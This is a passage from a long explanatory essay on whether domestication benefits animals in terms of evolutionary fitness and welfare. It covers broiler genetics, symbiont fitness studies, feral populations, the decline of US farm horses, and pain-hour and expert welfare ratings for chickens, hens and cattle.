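More importantly, a puppy's own characteristics affect its chances of surviving and breeding. If it resists disease or is good at getting food from people, its gene variants are more likely to spread. A broiler that resists disease better than its flockmates is slaughtered on the same day as they are. Selection among meat chickens happens almost entirely in the pedigree flocks. So free-roaming dogs are a better example of evolutionary success than broilers, although there are far fewer dogs.

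### Slaughtered birds and worker ants

A defender of the claim about chickens can reply that an animal's own descendants are the wrong measure, because a slaughtered broiler shares many gene variants with its relatives in the pedigree flock, and those relatives pass on copies. Most ants also leave no offspring, yet few biologists would call ants a failure for that reason. Worker ants rarely or never breed, but they feed and protect the queen's young, some of which become new queens and males.

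Biologists usually explain worker sterility by counting the copies of a gene variant that relatives carry. In a colony whose queen has mated once, a worker is as closely related to her sisters and brothers, on average, as she would be to her own offspring. A variant that makes her give up breeding can therefore spread if her work adds more fertile young to the queen's brood than the worker would have had herself.

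In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin treated sterile worker insects as a serious difficulty for his theory and answered that selection can act on families as well as individuals. He gave the example of a breeder who wants cattle with well-marbled meat. The breeder can judge the meat only after slaughtering the animal, but can still breed from its family.

Neeteson and colleagues explain that modern poultry companies similarly judge a pedigree bird partly by the records of its relatives, including its full and half siblings, so a bird with no offspring can still affect which of its relatives breed. The argument also holds when humans choose which birds breed, because fitness depends on the environment, and a chicken's environment includes the preferences of the company that owns it. If breeders favour a variant for fast growth and it spreads through a pure line, the variant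 has high fitness in that line.

The comparison with ants works less well for ordinary broilers, most of which have no influence on the choice of pedigree birds. They also do little to help one variant spread at the expense of another, because multiplying a pure line, even by 280,000, leaves each variant's share of the copies roughly unchanged. All the copies in broilers are gone within weeks. A variant becomes more common relative to others only when breeders choose more of its carriers as parents of the next pedigree generation.

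Broilers matter more in the competition between whole lines. Their sales pay for the pedigree flocks, much as worker ants support a queen. Neeteson and colleagues describe an earlier period when 10 to 20 companies each sold one or a few crosses and depended on their success. Different crosses dominated the market at different times, and many of the companies later merged. Some lines that sold badly presumably disappeared, while variants from more popular lines spread. At this level, slaughtered birds do help determine which genes survive, so the gene-level defence is fairly strong.

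A variant in chickens spreads because people want its effects, unlike one in worker ants, which spreads by helping the ants' relatives reproduce. It can therefore spread in chickens even if it lowers their fertility. *Impact of genetics and breeding on broiler production performance* reports that selection for rapid growth has harmed the birds' health and reduced their reproductive performance. Companies partly offset the reproductive decline by keeping separate female lines selected more heavily for egg production.

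Breeders can also change which traits they select for. They used to select mainly for production, but over the past four decades they have added traits such as leg health, and they give growth little or no weight in some lines used to produce slow-growing birds. A genetic variant with billions of copies under one breeding goal can lose its advantage when that goal changes. Selection changes in the wild too, but a handful of companies can deliberately change it for most of the world's broilers at once.

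The gene-level defence also applies only to the variants that breeders kept. Neeteson and colleagues cite DNA evidence that most of the genetic diversity chickens have lost disappeared centuries ago, when people formed the breeds, and that commercial breeding accounts for less than an eighth of the loss. Many ancestral variants are absent from commercial flocks, and by the gene-level standard they failed there, however many broilers hatch each year.

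## Comparing kept populations with free ones

Crediting domestication with the world's 1.5 billion cattle requires knowing how cattle would have done without it. Biologists address a similar question about any two species that live closely together, such as corals and the algae inside them, by comparing each partner's fitness in the association with its fitness outside it. For a cow or a chicken, the result depends heavily on what counts as "outside".

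### The test of mutualism

An association is a mutualism only if both partners gain from it, so testing for one requires measuring the fitness of each partner with and without the other, which makes four measurements.

Suppose that 100 algae living inside a host become 150 in a week. If 100 algae of the same kind become 200 in open water over the same week, the host is slowing its algae's growth. If the free algae instead drop to 80, perhaps because something eats them, the host is helping its algae. The host contains 150 algae in both cases, so that number alone cannot show whether the host helps or hinders them. World totals for chickens and cattle have the same limitation because they count only kept animals.

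The gain must also be net, as Hoang, Salguero-Gómez and colleagues specify in *The impacts of host association and perturbation on symbiont fitness* (2024). A farmer who protects hens from foxes may also crowd them so closely that disease spreads, and the test measures only the net effect.

Biologists call it exploitation when a larger partner gains by holding a smaller one that would reproduce faster elsewhere. In ordinary speech, exploitation means using someone unfairly. The ordinary kind can occur without the biological kind, since a farmer could treat a cow unfairly while her descendants multiply.

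### Bargain or exploitation

The journalist Stephen Budiansky argued in *The Covenant of the Wild: Why Animals Chose Domestication* that domestication was a bargain. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he holds that since the end of the Ice Age, the ancestors of domesticated animals attached themselves to humans for food and protection, much as mice and rats did. Another review, First Things' *Why Animals Came in from the Cold*, summarises his view as "animals chose us as much as we chose them". On this view, people could domesticate only species that were already disposed to it, and even cattle raised for slaughter benefit, because their kind survives.

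The claim that animals chose domestication is quite plausible for some species if it means that animals that tolerated people left more offspring than those that kept away, not that they made a literal choice. Lord and colleagues report that chicken domestication began when dry rice farming attracted red junglefowl, and that more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of human diets. If the early birds could leave but stayed, the rice fields probably suited them better than the forest. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a broiler in a closed shed, because it can't leave whether or not it benefits from being there.

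Pollan (2002), in *An Animal's Place*, calls domestication an instance of mutualism between species and says that people who see it as enslavement or exploitation are projecting a human idea of power onto an evolutionary process. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder (2015), in *Core questions in domestication research*, defines domestication as a coevolutionary mutualism, in which each side adapts to the other and both benefit. She finds that the evidence favours explanations based on niche construction over those based on optimal foraging. Niche construction is the process by which organisms alter their surroundings and so change the selection acting on them. Optimal foraging explanations predict what people will eat from the energy they gain for their effort.

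Lord and colleagues doubt that anyone can show coevolution in most cases. The spread of gene variants that let adults digest milk may be a human response to keeping cattle and camels. But 20,000 years is a short time to detect selection in a species as long-lived as humans, and later evidence has contradicted some apparent examples. Researchers proposed that extra copies of a gene for digesting starch were an adaptation to farming, but later work dated the selection to hundreds of thousands of years before farming began.

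*Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares about fifty published definitions of domestication. They differ on whether the domesticated organism has to benefit and whether one partner has to control the other, and some require both. The biologist Michael Purugganan limits domestication to a type of mutualism in which one organism protects, feeds and controls another and then eats it or takes resources from it.

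A relationship can be mutualistic in the biologist's sense even if one species controls the other. This weakens Pollan's argument, because he uses a claim about fitness to dismiss a complaint that is mainly about power and treatment. His critics could accept that cattle gained in fitness and still object to how farmers use them. The bargain theory is also strongest as an account of how domestication began, and a relationship that at first benefited both sides may not have continued to do so.

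Lord and colleagues define domestication as evolution in response to an environment created by human activity, which doesn't require either side to benefit. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects that this definition counts bed bugs and house sparrows as domesticated but not broiler chickens or racing horses. Broilers are excluded because Lord and colleagues require a domestic population to sustain itself in its human-made environment, a requirement Kohl calls arbitrary. He would instead call a population domesticated if it provides a service or resource to humans and evolves to provide more of it. His definition includes broilers, but it mentions only the benefit to humans. Under both definitions, whether the animals benefited has to be determined from evidence.

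### Microbes inside and outside their hosts

Microbes are the easiest organisms to test, because researchers can often grow them with and without their hosts. Biologists call an organism that lives in association with a larger host a symbiont. Hoang and colleagues searched for studies of symbionts that help their hosts, or at least do not seem to harm them, and found 63 with usable measurements of the symbiont's fitness. Only 11 of these compared symbionts living with a host to those living without one.

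The 11 studies provided 20 effect sizes, each a measured difference in fitness. On average, living with a host made no significant difference to the symbionts' fitness. The p-value was 0.53, meaning that if hosts had no effect, chance alone would produce an average difference at least this large about half the time.

This is weak evidence that symbionts gain nothing. Twenty measurements are few, they varied widely, and they combined cell counts, growth rates and other quantities that are hard to compare. The team also expressed each difference as a percentage of fitness inside the host:

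change = (fitness with host − fitness without host) / fitness with host

On this scale, a symbiont that does twice as well with its host scores plus 50 per cent, while one that does half as well scores minus 100 per cent. The team reduced extreme values by taking cube roots, but losses still count for more than equivalent gains, so the average could hide a modest benefit. The analysis still undermines the common assumption that symbionts generally benefit.

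In a separate analysis of 25 studies, Hoang and colleagues found that symbionts did better in older hosts than in younger ones, possibly because older hosts have more space and resources. This increase alone does not show that the association is good for the symbionts. Similarly, growth in the number of cattle over the centuries does not show that cattle do better kept than free, because it only compares one kept population with an earlier one.

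Garcia and Gerardo (2014), in *The symbiont side of symbiosis*, point out that researchers routinely compare hosts with and without symbionts but rarely compare symbionts with and without hosts. In one exception, researchers took bacterial strains that were common in wild bobtail squid and strains that were rare in them, and put both into young squid, filtered seawater and unfiltered seawater. The common strains grew as well as the rare ones in the squid and in filtered water, but declined in unfiltered water, probably because other organisms ate them or competed with them.

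For these bacteria, the squid seems to be a refuge from the open sea. The benefit also extends beyond the host, since the squid expels about 95 per cent of its bacteria every day and they are more abundant in water where squid live. An experiment that used only filtered water as the free environment would have missed the danger that makes living in the squid beneficial.

Coral algae provide striking evidence on the other side. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) reports that the algae double in about 3 days when free but take 70 to 100 days inside a coral. They pass about 95 per cent of what they make by photosynthesis to the coral, which keeps them short of nitrogen. In 90 days, free algae could in principle double 30 times, multiplying about a billionfold, while algae in a coral would double about once.

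No real population of algae grows a billionfold every three months for long, because free algae run out of nutrients and other organisms eat them. The doubling times measure how fast the algae divide under each set of conditions, but fitness also depends on how many survive. Garcia and Gerardo caution that slower growth in a host does not prove harm. Slower growth is still a reason to suspect that the coral gains at the algae's expense.

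The case for exploitation is better documented in *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled organism that carries green algae. Sørensen and colleagues report that free algae grow faster than captive ones at every light level tested. Carrying algae speeds the host's growth in bright light but slows it in the dark, and the host adjusts the number it carries so that it gives up as little nitrogen as possible for the carbon it receives. Some strains of host and alga can no longer live apart. A partnership can therefore become long-lasting and even inseparable without benefiting the smaller partner, although researchers have suggested that the host may protect the algae from viruses or strong light.

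### What the microbes can show about cattle

Garcia and Gerardo compare symbionts to cattle. They write that ranching increases the number of cattle, but that most cattle die before reproducing and so receive no fitness benefit. Early death alone does not show this, because many wild animals also die before breeding. Fitness is an animal's expected contribution to later generations, so a calf with a small chance of a long breeding life may have higher fitness than a calf with a larger chance of a short breeding life.

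A kept population can benefit even when its keepers eat part of it. *Can a Symbiont (Also) Be Food?* (Hoang, Morran and Gerardo, 2019) discusses ants that grow fungus for food. The fungus spreads as genetically near-identical copies, so the part the ants leave uneaten passes on almost all the genes that the eaten part would have. Cattle reproduce sexually, so the death of a steer can remove a combination of gene variants that no other animal has. But if ranchers keep enough breeding cows, the herd can grow even while they slaughter most of its males.

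The microbe studies show that a population can be fed by a stronger partner, depend on it and live with it for millions of years, and still have lost fitness. None of these conditions therefore proves that a kept population has benefited. The studies cannot establish whether cattle lost or gained fitness, because corals and farmers benefit differently from what they keep. A coral uses the sugar its algae make but gains little from more algae beyond a certain point, so it restrains their growth, whereas a beef farmer sells the animals' bodies and usually profits from having more of them.

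### Choosing what to compare a cow with

Sørensen and colleagues describe a model by Richard Law and Ulf Dieckmann that helps explain why people disagree about domestication. In the model, a host captures members of a weaker species, and those that remain free reproduce more slowly because they must avoid capture. If avoiding capture slows them enough, the captives reproduce faster than the free individuals. Selection can then favour the association in both species, and the weaker one may lose the ability to leave, even though it would have done best if the host had never existed.

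Suppose each member of the weaker species would leave 1.1 surviving offspring in captivity, 0.8 if it lived free but had to avoid the host, and 1.3 in a world without the host. The association looks like mutualism when captivity is compared with living free alongside the host, since each member leaves 0.3 more offspring, but like exploitation when captivity is compared with a world without the host, since each leaves 0.2 fewer.

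The history of cattle resembles the first comparison. The wild aurochs died out after people hunted it and took over much of its habitat, while its domestic descendants spread around the world. In *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals*, Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019) note that domestic cattle and horses outlasted their wild relatives, and conclude that human help has been highly adaptive for many domesticated animals. The writer Richard Francis takes a similar view in a book on domesticated mammals. According to Science News' *‘Domesticated’ explores how humans have altered animals*, he observes that wild goats, sheep, camels and wolves have also dwindled, and that domestic animals have the best chance of avoiding extinction in a world ruled by humans.

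People caused much of the danger that domestication protected animals from. The lecture notes *Michael Pollan, "An Animal's Place"* raise this objection to Pollan's comparison of 50 million dogs with 10,000 wolves in North America. Dogs are doing better than wolves partly because people cared for dogs and partly because they destroyed wolves. The ratio of dogs to wolves is a poor measure of what dogs gained, because it would be a tenth as large if people had left ten times as many wolves alive, even with the same number of dogs.

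One could instead compare cattle with the aurochs as it was when domestication began, about 10,300 years ago. Lord and colleagues consider this kind of comparison almost impossible. The wild ancestor is often extinct or unknown, and any surviving wild population has been evolving for as long as the domestic one. Interbreeding also complicates the comparison. Pigs in western Eurasia originally descended from Near Eastern wild boar, but they bred with European boar so often that almost none of their Near Eastern ancestry remains. The exception is laboratory populations whose founders have been stored, such as a line of yeast that researchers selected for fast growth for about 10,000 generations.

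A rough calculation still gives some idea of the gain. Suppose that 1,000 aurochs founded the domestic population, that cattle have had a generation every five years since then, and that half of each generation is female. To reach 1.5 billion, each cow would have needed to leave an average of about 1.007 breeding daughters, compared with exactly one in a stable aurochs population. On these assumptions, cattle became extremely numerous because a very small advantage built up over about 2,000 generations. Any reasonable number of founders gives a similar answer.

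The remaining possibility is to compare with a world in which humans never existed. Nobody knows how many aurochs it would contain, but 1.5 billion is unlikely. The Earth has about 130 million square kilometres of land free of permanent ice, so that would mean more than 11 aurochs per square kilometre, including in deserts and rainforests. Aurochs lived only in parts of Eurasia and North Africa, so the density there would have had to be several times higher.

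Cattle are therefore probably more numerous than they would be under any of these alternatives, which supports the claim that domestication increased their numbers. The same is very likely true of chickens. This comparison does not show how secure the larger populations are.

The test can also mislead when people breed animals that cannot live alone, because a population can appear to gain more from its keepers simply by losing the ability to live without them. Gering and colleagues give the example of bulldogs, whose short, stout bodies make most of them unable to mate without help. Bulldogs have many puppies because people like and breed them, often by artificial insemination. Their fitness without people would be close to zero, so the difference between their fitness with and without people is about as large as it could be. But part of that difference arose because breeders made the dogs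 worse at reproducing on their own.

### Animals that live without a keeper

Feral populations descend from domesticated animals but breed without deliberate human help, so they are the closest available evidence of how today's domesticated animals would do alone. Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, in *Getting Back to Nature*, list dogs, cats, rabbits, pigs, horses, donkeys, goats, sheep, cattle, camels and chickens among the animals that have formed such populations. People have also domesticated some feral animals again, including the ancestors of longhorn cattle in the Americas.

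Pigs and horses are probably the clearest cases. Large populations of free-living pigs persist even though people try to kill or sterilise them, and they cause an estimated 800 million dollars of damage a year in the United States alone. Przewalski's horses, long regarded as the last truly wild horses, descend from animals that the Botai culture of Central Asia kept thousands of years ago.

Pollan states that domesticated species cannot achieve a good life apart from humans. If he means that they could not live without farms, these cases count against the statement. Many pigs and horses do live without farms, though this does not show how good their lives are.

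Dogs are a harder case. Dingoes descend from domestic dogs that reached Australia at least 3,000 years ago, and they can live without people. Lord and colleagues still class street and village dogs as domestic because they depend on human food and waste. If people disappeared, some dogs would probably establish wild populations in suitable places, but there is no reason to expect hundreds of millions of wild dogs.

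Cats' dependence on humans can vary greatly with location. A study in a Mediterranean woodland with scattered farms used automatic cameras over 4,000 nights and recorded cats only at farms still in use. In Australia, where cats have few natural competitors, they live even in the remote Gibson Desert, though at much lower densities. Kohl uses this case against Lord and colleagues' definition, because the same species counts as domestic in Europe and wild in Australia without having evolved. The case is still useful for judging dependence on humans, because it shows that a population's ability to survive alone depends on both the animal and its surroundings.

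Feral chickens thrive on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, but many of their gene variants come from red junglefowl that Polynesian settlers brought to the Pacific centuries before Europeans introduced domestic chickens, so these birds are poor evidence that commercial chickens could do the same. Disorders linked to rapid growth can kill up to 20 per cent of a broiler flock even with a farmer's care, according to Gering and colleagues' review of maladaptation. Lord and colleagues add that broilers reproduce badly unless people manage their feeding closely. Without keepers, some village chickens would probably survive in warm places, but the broiler lines would almost certainly die out.

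Feral animals can also multiply quickly. In Australia, rabbits increased from dozens to millions in about a decade. But researchers mostly study populations that survived, and people tend to notice failed releases less than successful ones. *Getting Back to Nature* reports large differences in how long feral populations last but gives no general explanation. Experiments with fish suggest that a single generation of captive breeding can markedly reduce fitness in the wild.

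Pigs, horses, goats, rabbits and some cattle could probably persist as species without people, but bulldogs and broilers could not. Even the animals that survived would be far less numerous than they are now, because they would no longer get irrigated pasture or imported soya. The size of a kept population therefore depends largely on whether people continue to want to keep the animals.

### The fall of the American horse

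Working horses in the United States are an example of a kept population that people stopped wanting. In 1910, the federal census counted about 24 million horses and mules on farms, and roughly 3 million more horses lived elsewhere, many pulling wagons in towns. The farm total peaked at almost 27 million towards the end of the First World War, according to the Department of Agriculture's yearly estimates. The table gives approximate census figures, with the number of farm tractors for comparison.

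| Year | Horses on farms | Mules on farms | Tractors on farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 19.8 million | 4.2 million | very few |
| 1920 | 19.8 million | 5.4 million | 246,000 |
| 1930 | 13.5 million | 5.4 million | 920,000 |
| 1940 | 10.1 million | 3.8 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 5.4 million | 2.2 million | 3.4 million |

By 1959 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on American farms, 88 per cent fewer than in 1920. Tractors could do the work more cheaply, and lorries and cars had taken over most transport. No epidemic or shortage of feed caused the decline, and a horse in 1950 could pull a plough as well as one in 1910. The number of potential keepers had also grown, as the country's human population rose from 92 million in 1910 to 151 million in 1950.

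Farmers reduced the number of horses partly by breeding fewer foals and partly by selling horses for slaughter. If horses live for 20 years and are spread evenly across all ages, a population loses 5 per cent of its original number each year once breeding stops. Between 1940 and 1950, the number of horses on American farms fell each year by an average of about 4.5 per cent of the 1940 total. Reduced breeding alone could produce a decline this fast, without any horse dying earlier than usual.

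Mules are an even clearer example. A mule is the offspring of a male donkey and a mare, and is almost always sterile, so its fitness is practically zero. Yet the number of mules on American farms rose by more than a quarter between 1910 and 1920, entirely because farmers chose to breed more. Their number then held steady through the 1920s while the number of horses fell by almost a third, partly because cotton farms in the South, which relied heavily on mules, were slow to adopt tractors.

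Wild animals also depend on conditions they don't control. A panda population would collapse without bamboo, but this doesn't mean pandas are poorly adapted to their environment. The difference between kept and wild populations is mainly one of degree, but it matters for predicting how long a population will last. Wild animals usually face several limits at once, and a species with a wide range may lose its food in one region while keeping it in another. Almost all American working horses depended on the same demand for pulling power, and their population of 25 million did little to protect them when engines met that demand instead.

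Horses were never close to extinction as a species. Around 60 million remain worldwide, many of them in countries where they work. American numbers fell when demand for horses fell and recovered once people wanted them for riding. The American Horse Council, an industry body, estimated that the country had about 6.6 million in 2023. Even the feral horses of the western states depend partly on human preferences. A 1971 law protects them, and Gering and colleagues connect their legal status to their place in the region's culture.

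Demand for an animal's product can also rise while the number of animals falls. The United States had about 25 million dairy cows in the mid-1940s and now has fewer than 10 million, which together produce nearly twice as much milk. Each cow gives about five times as much as her predecessors did. Breeding for milk yield makes individual cows more valuable but also allows farmers to keep fewer of them.

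## Judging the quality of the animals' lives

Welfare scientists assess how well animals live by examining their health and behaviour, testing what they want and estimating how much time they spend in pain. Researchers can often use these methods to show that one way of keeping animals is worse than another, but it is much harder to show whether the animals' lives are good or bad overall.

### Health, behaviour and preferences

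A vet can count wounds, broken bones, lame animals and deaths on a farm, but still has to work out how much each condition bothers the animal. Painkillers can provide evidence of this. If a lame cow walks better after being given the anaesthetic lidocaine, she was probably limping because her leg hurt. *The Importance of Measurement to Improve the Welfare of Livestock* cites studies with this result. In another experiment, lame broiler chickens ate more feed containing a painkiller than birds that walked normally, and the lamest birds ate the most.

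Deaths are easier to measure than pain, but a low death rate doesn't guarantee good welfare. *The environmental cost of welfare-driven policy changes in UK egg production* reports that hen mortality was lowest in cages. *Welfare assessment of laying hens in furnished cages and non-cage systems* found fewer deaths and fractures in furnished cages, which contain a nest and perches, but hens in the non-cage systems had stronger bones, moved more and were less fearful. When the researchers combined all their measures into one score, the systems did not differ significantly. Someone who gave fear more weight than fractures could have preferred the non-cage systems based on the same data.

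In a preference test, researchers let the animal choose. They may offer a hen two pens, or make her push open a weighted door to reach something she wants. By adding weight to the door, they can compare how hard she will work for that thing with how hard she will work for food. Hens that are about to lay will push heavy doors to reach a nest, so lacking one is probably a serious deprivation.

These tests only rank the options on offer. A hen may work hard to leave a very bad pen for a slightly better one, so her choice does not show that life in the second pen is good. Researchers have also not run the tests for many of the most important cases. They know little about how strongly broilers want to forage, perch or dustbathe, or how unpleasant the birds find heat stress.

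Since no single measure is enough, researchers often ask experts to combine the evidence. For *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (2025), Bennett, Balcombe and Maggs recruited 13 animal scientists to score British farming from 0 (extreme suffering) to 100 (the highest achievable welfare). The panel scored 12 criteria, such as feeding, disease and the ability to behave normally, over the animals' whole lives. Members first worked alone, then saw one another's anonymous scores, discussed them and could revise their own.

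The formula for combining the criteria gives extra weight to low scores, because the panel did not think that plentiful food, for example, could fully make up for thirst. An animal that scores 70 for food and 30 for water therefore gets a combined score below the simple average of 50.

### Adding up time in pain

The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group, measures poor welfare by the hours animals spend in pain, which it defines as any unpleasant experience, including hunger, fear and frustration. It divides pain into four levels. An animal can ignore Annoying pain most of the time. It is aware of Hurtful pain most of the time, and although it still eats and forages, it is unlikely to play or dustbathe. Disabling pain is continuously distressing and prevents all enjoyment. Excruciating pain, such as the pain of scalding, is intolerable even for a few seconds.

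Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework* describes the method. Researchers choose a population, list the harms its members face and divide each harm into stages, such as the first days after a fracture and the weeks of healing. For each stage, they use published studies to estimate how long it lasts, how much of that time the animal spends at each level of pain, and what share of the population it affects. They then multiply these figures and add up the results for all the stages.

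Suppose a leg disorder lasts 100 waking hours and affects 40 per cent of a flock. If the affected birds spend 20 of those hours in Disabling pain, 50 in Hurtful pain and 30 in Annoying pain, the averages for the whole flock are 8, 20 and 12 hours. These averages may not match any one bird's experience, since 60 per cent of the flock don't have the disorder. The researchers enter most of their estimates as ranges, and a computer draws thousands of random values from them to produce a range for the result.

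### Results for meat chickens

The Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* compares conventional broilers, which reach 2.5 kilograms in 42 days, with slower-growing birds that take 56 days under a voluntary welfare scheme. The Institute estimates that the slower-growing birds suffer less, even though they live two weeks longer, because fast growth causes much of the lameness and heart disease in broilers and brings these problems on earlier.

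Each slower-growing bird spends about 33 fewer hours in Disabling pain than a faster-growing one (uncertainty range 13 to 53 hours). It also spends 25 fewer seconds in Excruciating pain and 79 fewer hours in Hurtful pain. The range for Hurtful pain runs from 260 fewer hours to 99 more, so the evidence of improvement there is weak. According to Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly*, the slower-growing birds spend slightly more time in Annoying pain, probably because they live longer.

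The Institute gives the reductions as 66 per cent for Disabling pain, 24 per cent for Hurtful pain and 78 per cent for Excruciating pain. These percentages imply that a conventional broiler spends about 50 hours in Disabling pain, 330 hours in Hurtful pain and 32 seconds in Excruciating pain. If the bird is awake for 17 hours a day, the average that Our World in Data uses, it has about 714 waking hours in its life. It would then spend 7 per cent of that time in Disabling pain and 46 per cent in Hurtful pain, or somewhat less if different pains overlap.

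These figures leave out infections, skin burns from dirty litter and several other problems more common in fast-growing birds. They also leave out slaughter. The Welfare Footprint Institute estimates that effective electrical stunning causes the average broiler about 70 seconds of Disabling pain and 1 second of Excruciating pain. When slaughterhouses use a stunning setting that damages the carcass less, the estimates rise to 156 seconds of Disabling pain and 70 seconds of Excruciating pain. The choice of setting could therefore triple the Excruciating pain in a broiler's life.

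The parents of broilers have much worse lives. They carry genes for rapid growth but must stay thin enough to breed, so farmers restrict their feed, sometimes feeding them only every second day. A conventional breeding hen spends at least 2,000 hours in Disabling pain and 4,170 in Hurtful pain from hunger alone. She produces about 140 chickens for meat, so her hunger adds roughly 14 hours of Disabling pain per broiler.

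### Results for laying hens

*Welfare Footprint Project*, an article about the method, reports that a hen in an indoor aviary spends 275 fewer hours in Disabling pain, 2,313 fewer in Hurtful pain and 4,645 fewer in Annoying pain than a hen in a conventional cage. Compared with a hen in a furnished cage, she spends 1,410 fewer hours in Hurtful pain and 4,065 fewer in Annoying pain, with no clear reduction in Disabling pain.

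The reductions in pain compared with a conventional cage add up to 7,233 hours, but a laying life of 50 weeks contains only about 5,950 waking hours. The total is larger because the researchers count the hours for each problem separately, and a hen can have a broken bone, no nest and no room to move at the same time. Rethink Priorities points out that the Institute has since argued that simultaneous pains partly displace one another, because an animal has limited attention. Simple addition therefore probably overstates the suffering of animals with many problems.

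The comparison of Disabling pain also depends heavily on how the frustration of having no nest is graded. A hen in a conventional cage spends an estimated 431 hours in Disabling pain, about 324 of them because she has nowhere to build a nest. Fractures of the keel, the large breastbone, account for only 63. If the frustration is graded as Hurtful instead, the caged hen's total falls to 107 hours, probably less than in an aviary, where it is about 156. Aviary hens would still spend far less time in Hurtful pain. Hens will push heavy doors to reach a nest, which supports a severe grade but doesn't prove that the frustration prevents all enjoyment.

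Rethink Priorities tested how much such results depend on who makes the judgments. It asked three poultry scientists to redo four of the Institute's estimates, using only the studies the Institute had cited. For each pair of raters, it divided the overlap between their ranges by the total span they covered. If one rater says 10 to 20 hours and another says 15 to 25, the overlap is 5 hours out of 15, or a third. The average overlap was usually below half, so the raters were probably too confident in their ranges.

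The scientists agreed more about the severity of short, violent harms, such as electrocution and fractures during transport, than about chronic peritonitis (an abdominal infection) or heat stress. Chronic harms account for most of the hours of pain, so this disagreement is a problem for the overall results. The Institute's estimates were mostly lower than the other scientists', which suggests that it does not generally exaggerate pain. But one of its low estimates was for heat stress in slower-growing broilers, the birds it recommends, so a general tendency to estimate low could still bias the results in favour of the reform.

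A larger study of hens may settle some of these disagreements. *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, a forthcoming Welfare Footprint Institute book by more than 60 scientists, will cover hens, their parents and male chicks from hatching to slaughter.

### The zero point of a life worth living

In 2009, the Farm Animal Welfare Council, which advised the British government, proposed that every farm animal should have at least a life worth living, meaning one in which the good outweighs the bad for the animal. Applying this standard requires a zero point at which good and bad exactly balance, but most welfare scales don't have one.

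On the scale that Bennett and colleagues used, zero is extreme suffering, but no score marks the point where life becomes good on balance, so the broilers' score of 39 could be above or below that point. In *Broiler welfare trade-off* (2019), Bracke, Koene and colleagues had 27 experts score different ways of keeping chickens from 0 to 10, and set 5.5 as the lowest acceptable score. Conventional farms scored 3.7 in the European Union and 2.9 in the United States. But a life that is unacceptable by the standards of good farming could still be slightly better than not living. The researchers also asked each expert to include at least one system scoring below 3 and one above 7, so the scores partly reflect the instructions.

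One could define a neutral hour as one that an animal would lose nothing by sleeping through. People can sometimes make this judgment about their own experiences, such as a dull wait or a visit to the dentist, but animals cannot report it. Even if they could, judgments about single hours would not settle the value of a whole life. That also requires deciding how many mildly pleasant hours make up for an hour of severe pain, and people disagree about this even for their own lives.

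Researchers also have much less evidence about pleasure than about pain. The Welfare Footprint method has a version for pleasant experiences, but the results for chickens described above cover only pain. An animal that spends 50 hours in severe pain could have a good life or a bad one, depending on what the rest of its life is like.

### Expert ratings of farm animals

The agricultural economist Bailey Norwood did use a scale with a zero point, from −10 to 10, for a book on American farming. The table compares his scores with those of the British panel.

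| Animal | British panel (0 to 100) | Norwood (−10 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Beef cattle | 58.5 | 6 |
| Dairy cattle | 43 | 4 |
| Meat chickens | 39 | 3 |
| Cage-free laying hens | 44 in barns, 51 with outdoor access | 2 |
| Caged laying hens | 32 in colony cages | −8 in conventional cages |
| Indoor pigs | 27 | −2 |

The rankings are fairly similar, with beef cattle at the top and caged hens and pigs at the bottom. The ratings for hens differ partly because British colony cages are furnished and the American ones were bare. The bigger disagreement is over which animals have positive lives. Faunalytics' *Rating Animals’ Quality Of Life* describes a study that rated no farm animal's life as positive. Beef cattle did best, with largely neutral lives and short periods of extreme stress and pain during dehorning, transport and slaughter. Conventional broilers, which Norwood gave a 3, were among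 the lowest.

In an exchange that Knutsson (2013) published, Norwood calls his scores "little more than judgment calls" and says that slaughter barely affected them because it is brief. He also says that killing male chicks would count against eggs even if the chicks felt nothing, so his scores for eggs include some moral disapproval as well as an estimate of the hens' welfare.

Experts' judgments may also depend on their backgrounds. According to Faunalytics' *Animal Science Faculty Attitudes Toward Animal Welfare*, over half of the American animal science faculty surveyed considered the main farming methods appropriate for the welfare of each major kind of livestock, including laying hens and meat birds. This is hard to reconcile with the low scores from welfare scientists, although a method considered appropriate may still give the animals poor lives.

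Beef cattle probably score well because many spend much of their lives grazing, with room to move and other cattle for company. Dairy cows have more health problems. About 30 per cent of those in Britain are lame, and the panel thought that reducing this to 5 per cent would raise their score from 43 to 56, partly because the changes needed would also give them more comfortable places to rest. The dairy cows' score does not cover the calves the industry produces for veal, whose lives Norwood rated at −8.

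### Pet dogs and free-roaming dogs

Neither Norwood nor the British panel rated dogs, and no comparable scores cover both pets and free-roaming dogs. A healthy pet dog with regular food, exercise, veterinary care and company would probably score well above zero. Its owner usually wants it to be happy, whereas a broiler farmer can make money even when the birds are in chronic pain.

People's affection doesn't always protect dogs from harm. In *Notes on Progress*, Pasternack gives the example of pugs, which have trouble breathing partly because breeders selected them for flat faces. She compares them to broiler chickens, whose hearts and legs have not kept up with their growth. Some pets spend most of the day alone. The average pet dog may have a good life, but conditions vary widely from dog to dog.

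Free-roaming dogs have more control over where they go and whom they mate with, but less protection from hunger, disease and traffic. In the Indian study described above, only 19 per cent of free-ranging puppies survived to reproductive age, and people caused many of the deaths. An adult with a reliable source of food may live quite well, but a puppy that starves at six weeks has probably had a bad life, and several puppies die young for every one that reaches adulthood.

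### Lives in the wild

Most wild animals that produce many young lose most of them. Suppose a wild junglefowl hen hatches 15 chicks over her lifetime. If the population is stable, on average two survive to breed and 13 die first, from cold, hunger, disease or predators. Wolves have fewer young and generally lose a smaller share, but in 2005 distemper killed most of the pups born in Yellowstone National Park.

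Farms do far better by this measure. Bracke and colleagues give a mortality of 3 to 5 per cent for conventional European broilers, so at least 95 per cent reach slaughter age. But farmers slaughter them at about six weeks, whereas junglefowl in captivity live for 3 to 11 years. Faunalytics' *From Wild Jungle Fowl To Monstrous Broiler Chickens* cites a study in which mortality was seven times higher among broilers slaughtered at nine weeks instead of five. The low death rate on broiler farms is therefore partly a result of slaughtering the birds before they can die of health problems.

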